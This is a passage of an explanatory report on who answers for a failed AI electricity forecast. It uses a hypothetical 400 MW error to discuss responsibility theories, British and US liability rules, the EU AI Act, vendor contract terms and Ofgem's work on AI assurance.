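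In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the Harvard political theorist Dennis Thompson described another difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. Here, a developer at the vendor tested the new version only on its yearly average error. A procurement manager at the operator signed a contract that didn't require notice of updates. Another manager had cancelled a second forecast to save money, and the shift engineer accepted the figure on the screen. Each can truthfully say that the outage would not have happened without the others.

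Thompson asked whether each person's act or omission contributed to the result, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. The engineer didn't know about the update and had no way to find out, which is a good excuse. The procurement manager didn't know either, but could have foreseen that a hosted model would change, so that excuse is weaker. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson put more weight on deciding in advance who must watch for such failures. An operator could name one person to approve every new version of a forecast. If nobody had checked Thursday's update, that person would have to explain why.

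In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, argued that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it, and that this protects the system and its makers. She compared that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her main cases are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, neither of which involved machine learning.

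In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking at a phone, so she bore some of the blame, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of its drivers.

In the 400 MW case, the engineer is the obvious crumple zone. An internal report could correctly record that "the engineer accepted the forecast" and include no further explanation. The experiments on automation bias showed that people often accept wrong advice from a tool that is usually right, so such a report would blame the engineer for a predictable reaction. To judge the engineer fairly, an investigator would need to know what the screen showed, how long the engineer had to decide and whether a second forecast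 was available.

### The claims, one party at a time

The engineer probably faces discipline but not a lawsuit. In English law an employer usually has to pay for its staff's negligence at work, and it has more money than they do, so claimants sue the operator.

The households would struggle to recover anything from the operator. In Britain, compensation for a power cut in normal weather usually starts only after 12 hours or more, and this one lasted two hours. The rule in *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) would limit a negligence claim. Contractors had cut a cable and stopped a steel factory's furnace. The Court of Appeal let the factory recover £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, but not £1,767 for the metal it could not process while the power was off. A household whose freezer burned out might therefore have a claim, but a café that lost only an evening's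 trade would probably have none.

The operator's claim against the vendor depends on the contract. If the contract didn't promise a level of accuracy or notice of updates, the vendor may not have broken it. Software contracts also often limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees. If the operator pays £200,000 a year, the vendor would cover at most a fifth of the £1 million. The vendor could also argue that the operator lost nothing, because it charged the £600,000 to customers. A well-drafted contract would count costs passed on to customers as the operator's loss and require the operator to give customers any money it recovers for those costs.

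The regulator can be at fault too, for instance if it encouraged the purchase or ignored earlier warnings. A parliamentary committee can question its leaders, and a court can decide whether it acted lawfully. But English courts rarely make a regulator compensate people for poor supervision.

Customers therefore pay most of the bill. The operator adds the £600,000 to its balancing charge, which comes to about 2p for each of Britain's roughly 28 million homes, and less once businesses pay their share. The homes that lost power bear the other £400,000. If the vendor pays its full £200,000 and the operator passes it on, customers still bear £800,000.

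A fine may not change this. When a regulator fines a network company, the company's shareholders normally pay. NESO has no private shareholders, so if the regulator lets it recover a fine through its charges, customers pay for the mistake twice. Otherwise the cost falls on the government, which owns NESO, and therefore on taxpayers. In Britain the fine goes to the Treasury, not to the people who lost power. An order to compensate those people would help them more, though other customers might end up funding it.

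Non-profit operators in the United States raise the same problem. In 2008 FERC issued guidance that refused to let regional operators automatically pass on penalties for breaking reliability rules. They have to ask each time, and they can seek to charge the penalty to a member company that caused the breach. A software vendor is not usually a member, so the operator would have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

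Consequences for senior people may deter a non-profit operator more than a fine. The government's *Review of Ofgem*, a summary of responses to a call for evidence, records broad support for a senior manager regime, which would make named executives accountable. Some respondents doubted that Ofgem had the capacity to run one or worried about its effect on innovation. Such a regime would also reduce the risk that Elish describes, because an executive would answer for the decision to run a hosted forecast with no second source. Senior executives can face consequences without such a regime, as when NESO's chief executive resigned after the inquiries into the June heatwave, though those inquiries didn't concern AI.

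### What Ofgem can enforce

Ofgem's May 2026 guidance states that an organisation "cannot outsource responsibility or accountability" for safety, security, fairness or sustainability, whatever it buys. If using AI leads a company to break its licence, that use neither excuses nor mitigates the breach. Ofgem can fine a regulated company up to 10% of its turnover and order it to compensate consumers and put things right.

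These powers come from legislation, not the guidance, and apply to breaches of licence conditions and other legal requirements. A company needs a licence to distribute or transmit electricity, and the licence lists conditions the company must meet. Some are precise, and others are broad principles such as treating customers fairly. Ofgem's web page *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* describes the guidance as good practice "which we encourage the sector to adopt". If the guidance conflicts with the law or a licence, the law or licence prevails.

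Energy UK, the industry's trade association, pushed for this distinction in its response to the first draft of Ofgem's guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in the energy sector guidance* (2025). It asked Ofgem to make clear that failing to follow the guidance would not in itself lead to enforcement, and objected to a line that "expected" every organisation to appoint an AI officer. Ofgem says it revised the text to clarify its purpose, scope and effect. The current version suggests only that companies consider the benefits of appointing one.

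A 400 MW forecasting error is not automatically a breach, because no general rule makes such errors unlawful. Ofgem would have to show, for example, that the operator had failed to keep the system within its security standard or to run it efficiently. If Ofgem showed that, blaming the vendor would not excuse the operator. Evidence that the operator had tested the tool and kept a fallback might still affect the size of a fine, because Ofgem's general penalty policy considers how a breach happened.

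Under the guidance, the operator stays responsible to the regulator, but a contract can share the financial risk. Ofgem wants contracts along the supply chain to allocate the risks of AI and state clearly who is legally liable. It recognises that a buyer may have little say in a tool's design and rely heavily on what the developer discloses, so it expects suppliers to help explain outputs and users to have access to information about how the tool can fail and how to recognise a misleading result. But the vendor usually holds no energy licence, so Ofgem can't fine it for breaching one, and in practice the operator has to obtain this information by contract.

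Energy UK pointed out two weaknesses in this approach. If Ofgem made the guidance enforceable only against licensed companies, unlicensed competitors could do the same work under looser rules. Licensees also have to use some organisations, such as the bodies that run the industry's shared codes, so they can't negotiate better AI terms by threatening to switch supplier.

### US rules that judge the operator

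After the 2003 blackout, Congress made reliability standards mandatory. NERC now writes and enforces them under FERC's supervision, and a violation can cost more than $1.5 million a day. The standards bind the organisations that NERC registers, such as system operators and transmission owners, but not the vendors that sell to them.

Most of the standards apply to the result, whatever tool the operator used. If a 400 MW forecast error pushes power flows past a critical limit for longer than the standards allow, which is at most 30 minutes, the operator is in breach even if someone else produced the forecast. One standard is a response to the alarm failure at FirstEnergy, which involved ordinary software. It requires operators to have a monitor that alerts staff when the alarm system stops working.

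NERC's supply chain standard, CIP-013, comes closest to regulating the purchase. It requires operators to plan for cyber risks when buying important systems, including how vendors will report security incidents and how the operator will check that software is genuine. But NERC doesn't audit the terms of the contract or the vendor's compliance with it. The cyber standards also focus on equipment whose failure could affect the grid within 15 minutes, so a day-ahead forecast run on a vendor's computers would often fall outside them. Even where the standards apply, a badly trained update isn't a security incident.

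People who lose money also have a harder time recovering it because FERC has approved tariffs that make several regional operators, including MISO, liable only for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. A main reason is that customers would otherwise pay for the damages and insurance. An operator that accepted one bad forecast from a tool with a good record would rarely be grossly negligent, but one that ignored repeated warnings about the tool might be.

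The protection goes further in Texas. Panda Power sued ERCOT in 2016, claiming that misleading forecasts of electricity shortages had led it to spend $2.2 billion on power plants. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held 5–4 that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which stops people from suing the state for damages without its consent. The case did not involve AI, but the same immunity would make it hard to sue ERCOT over an AI forecast. ERCOT would still answer to the state's utility commission and legislature.

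### Which grid tools the EU AI Act covers

Unlike the British and US rules, the European Union's AI Act puts duties directly on the vendor. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI "safety components" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

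As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A recital describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect its physical integrity or people and property but aren't necessary for it to function. Its examples are fire alarm controls in data centres and water pressure monitors. It excludes tools used only for cyber security. For the grid, this suggests the following divisions, although regulators and courts could draw them differently.

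| Tool | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI that disconnects equipment to prevent damage | Safety component | It directly protects equipment and people |
| AI that detects dangerous overheating in a substation | Probably a safety component | It resembles a pressure monitor |
| Alarm grouping | Depends on use | Staff may rely on it to notice danger, or only to tidy the screen |
| Dispatch advice and reserve setting | Unclear | Both affect security, but people or other software act on the output |
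| Demand, wind and solar forecasting | Probably outside | The grid needs forecasts to function, and they don't directly protect anything |
| Ranking equipment for replacement | Usually outside | It guides spending, unless it also triggers an urgent shutdown |
| Connection studies and long-term planning | Outside | Years and many other checks separate the output from any danger |

The 400 MW forecast could fall on either side of the boundary. The vendor would cite the recital, since operators can't run a grid without forecasts. A household could reply that the forecast's failure did endanger people, such as those who depend on medical equipment at home. The vendor probably has the better argument, because the household's reading would make almost any tool that affects the electricity supply high-risk. If the vendor is right, the Act's main duties would apply to a substation heat detector that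 never failed but not to the forecast that caused the outage.

If a tool is high-risk, the provider has to manage its risks, document how it works, build in logging, supply usable instructions and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act also requires the design to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. For this category of infrastructure tool, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside assessor. The provider must report any serious incident, and must do so within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, so the provider could not release an update like Thursday's without one if it went beyond the changes already assessed.

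The deployer must follow the tool's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, and keep the logs under the deployer's control for at least six months. An operator that substantially modifies a high-risk tool, or turns an ordinary tool to a high-risk use, takes on the provider's duties. Either party can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a breach, though each member state decides how far fines apply to public bodies. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk AI decisions, but that right does not cover infrastructure tools, so the 20,000 households could not use it.

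None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, including electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Tools on the market before the relevant date will generally come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly.

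A separate EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, will apply to vendors sooner. It covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, including defects that an update introduces. A person can claim for injury or damage to private property without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive excludes purely financial losses, so it might cover a damaged freezer but not the £600,000 of extra electricity.

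### What to put in the contract

Where such duties don't apply, or don't apply yet, the contract is the operator's main way to get information from a vendor. Several published texts can serve as starting points. In March 2025, procurement specialists working with the European Commission updated their model clauses for buying AI, with one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. IEEE 3119, a procurement standard from the engineers' association IEEE, covers the process from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. In December 2025, the US cyber agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partners including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. These texts bind a grid operator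 only if the operator or its government adopts them.

Model documentation mainly addresses what vendors keep secret. The vendor should list the type of model, the period and places its training data cover, the conditions in which it makes large errors, and the suppliers of weather and other data. The EU's high-risk clauses require technical documentation and instructions for use. The December 2025 guidance advises operators to ask equipment vendors where their products contain AI. A vendor can add AI to a familiar control system without the operator noticing. Documentation doesn't make a complex model understandable, and it helps only if somebody at the operator can read it.

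Logs make up for the operator's lack of access to a hosted model, so the contract should require the records needed to trace a change like the 300 MW fall in the solar forecast, including a working copy of each past version of the model. These records should be kept long enough for later reviews. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short for a review like Ofgem's of the June heatwave, whose conclusions are due more than seven months after the event. MISO's coding error affected eight planning years, so records for a tool used in capacity studies need to be kept for at least that long.

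Grid operators can address silent retraining by requiring vendors to give notice of updates. US federal procurement rules issued in April 2025 direct agencies to require notice before a vendor adds new AI features. A grid operator needs more than that, and could ask for two weeks' notice, a parallel run of the old and new versions, and the right to go back to the old one. If the two versions had run side by side on Friday, staff would have seen how they differed before the evening peak. Urgent fixes need an exception, but the vendor can still announce them when it makes them.

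Audit and test rights help with secrecy and, to a lesser extent, complexity. An outside auditor can inspect a confidential model without revealing it to the operator. Test rights let the operator run its own difficult cases and what-if comparisons, which can show how a model behaves even when nobody can explain its weights. The contract should guarantee enough test runs at a known price. These rights are worth little to an operator without the skills to use them, so several operators might sensibly pay for a shared test team.

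A vendor may learn from one customer that its tool is failing. Incident reports let other customers learn of the failure and spot problems with suppliers they share. The contract should define an incident as any serious error, not only a cyberattack, and require the vendor to report similar failures at other customers without naming them. Frontier Economics' *Response to Ofgem's call for input on AI assurance* (2026) lists a common failure at other firms using the same provider among the events that should trigger a review of a high-impact tool.

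A liability cap affects whether the vendor has a reason to remove the causes of opacity. The EU model clauses leave liability for the parties to negotiate. Without a cap, a vendor facing a 5% chance each year of a £1 million loss has to add about £50,000 a year to its price, and a small company may be unable to take the risk at all. A better arrangement would keep a modest cap for honest forecasting errors, which no vendor can rule out, and set a much higher one for failing to keep logs or notify the operator before an update, which any vendor can avoid.

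Exit terms protect the operator's skills and its access to evidence. The vendor should hand over the data and logs in a usable form and keep the service running while the operator switches to a replacement. An independent third party could store past versions of the tool in case the vendor goes out of business during an inquiry. But an operator that can no longer forecast or schedule without the tool can't use even a generous exit clause. The US federal rules call for protection against dependence on one vendor, and the December 2025 guidance stresses fallbacks that let an operator keep running when the AI fails.

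A large system operator can probably negotiate most of these terms, but a small local network buying a standard product may have to accept the vendor's terms. This is a reason for operators to buy jointly or for regulators to publish a common set of minimum terms.

### Yu's review and more autonomous tools

Contracts become more important as tools take over more decisions. The terms of reference for Lucy Yu's review, in *Review of AI deployment in the electricity networks* (2025), already mentioned the prospect of "autonomous grids". Her final report, published on 8 September 2026, makes "establishing clear governance for increasing autonomy" one of its four areas of recommendations.

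The move to risk-based operation could change accountability the most. Operators now prepare largely for fixed worst cases, such as the loss of a major line. According to Xinhua, the review recommends using continuous estimates of the likelihood and impact of disruptions to guide operation by 2035 and planning by 2036. This could cut costs while maintaining or improving reliability. A reviewer can check a fixed rule by asking whether the system could have survived the loss of that line. Under a risk-based rule, however, the operator would comply if its estimated risk was acceptable, and that estimate might come from a bought model. The regulator would then be judging the operator against a standard that depends partly on the model, so it would need its own way to test the model.

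The review also recommends a national centre to help test AI tools and introduce them across the network. This could ease the skills shortage, since each company would no longer need its own expert testers. It would also create another hand in Thompson's sense. If the centre approves a forecasting tool that later fails, the operator will cite the approval, so the centre would have to state which version it tested and under what conditions.

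These are recommendations to government, not policy. Martin McCluskey, the minister who announced the review's publication, said an AI in Energy Strategy would follow next year.

### What counts as good evidence

Ofgem began looking at what evidence a company should have by running a call for input on AI assurance from 17 June to 12 August 2026. Assurance here means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets relevant criteria. Ofgem said assurance covers a tool's whole life, from design and testing to monitoring and periodic review, and asked how rigorous it should be for safety-critical uses. Ofgem proposed no new legal requirements.

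The respondents agreed that the amount of evidence should depend on the risk, but stressed different gaps. The Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors, drew on a roundtable with audit leaders from energy companies for its *Ofgem AI Assurance Call for Input*. Some of these leaders were still trying to find out where their companies used AI. It can be part of a third party's system, so staff may rely on an output without realising that AI influenced it. The institute wants Ofgem to recognise internal audit as a key source of independent assurance. That would benefit its members, but its point about hidden AI is still sound, because companies can't test or log tools they don't know they have.

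Oxera, an economics consultancy, asked Ofgem to clarify how accountability is divided between regulated firms and their AI suppliers. It also wants continuous monitoring against messy real-world data instead of occasional audits, and numerical limits instead of vague terms such as "algorithmic fairness". Continuous monitoring suits hosted tools better, because an audit in January would have found nothing wrong with the forecast that failed after Thursday's update. Numerical limits need to be chosen carefully, since the same update would have passed a limit on average error.

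Frontier Economics proposes asking separately whether the decision to use the tool was reasonable on the evidence at the time, whether the tool has since performed as expected, and what the company owes the people it harmed. The operator in the example might have reasonably chosen a good forecast and still owe something to the people in the 20,000 homes. Paying them would not prove that it should never have bought the tool. Frontier also warns that having a human reviewer is evidence of control only if tests show that the reviewer changes outcomes.

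In November Ofgem followed up with a consultation, *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, which proposes good practice guidance. If Ofgem adopts it as proposed, the guidance will have the same limited legal force as Ofgem's guidance on ethical use. techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026), published on 30 November, addresses the same concerns about assurance across essential services.

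### Whether strict responsibility deters useful tools

The main objection to holding operators responsible for every tool they buy is that they will buy too few. Frontier Economics explains that a firm that keeps only part of a tool's benefit but pays for every bad outcome may reject tools that would help customers overall, while a firm that pays for none of the bad outcomes has little reason to test and monitor properly.

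An invented example shows both effects. A tool saves £5 million a year, of which the operator keeps 10%, or £500,000. Its errors cost an average of £1 million a year. A testing programme costing £200,000 a year would reduce the cost of errors to £400,000. Testing would therefore raise the combined net gain to customers and the operator from £4 million to £4.4 million a year.

| Who pays for errors | Operator's gain without tests | Operator's gain with tests | What the operator does |
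|---|---|---|---|
| The operator pays for all | −£500,000 | −£100,000 | Rejects the tool |
| The operator pays for 10% | £400,000 | £260,000 | Uses it without tests |
| The operator pays for 10% if it tests, and for all if it doesn't | −£500,000 | £260,000 | Uses it with tests |

Only the last rule leads to the best result. It works much like the prudence test that US commissions apply to spending.

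Ofgem's position is less strict than the one in the first row. It holds the operator responsible for meeting the terms of its licence but doesn't make it pay for every forecasting error, and customers cover most balancing costs. The financial objection is therefore weak for NESO. Fear of public blame could still discourage its managers, because they rarely get as much attention for a tool that saves money as for one outage.

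No one has published figures on how many useful tools British operators have rejected because of responsibility rules. There is better evidence that uncertainty discourages them from adopting AI. The government lists unclear regulatory expectations among the possible barriers, according to Xinhua, and companies told Yu that they were unsure how to test and govern AI. Clearer rules on what counts as adequate testing would help reduce that uncertainty while keeping operators responsible for their decisions.

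The case for keeping responsibility with the operator is strong. The operator chooses the tool, decides how much to rely on it and controls the fallback, while customers have no contract with the vendor and can't choose another grid. An operator that must answer for the result also has a reason to insist on logs and notice of updates. If it could blame the vendor instead, it would be better off not knowing how the tool worked. But a regulator can't apply the last rule in the table unless it can tell good testing from bad, and Ofgem hasn't yet settled what evidence would be enough.
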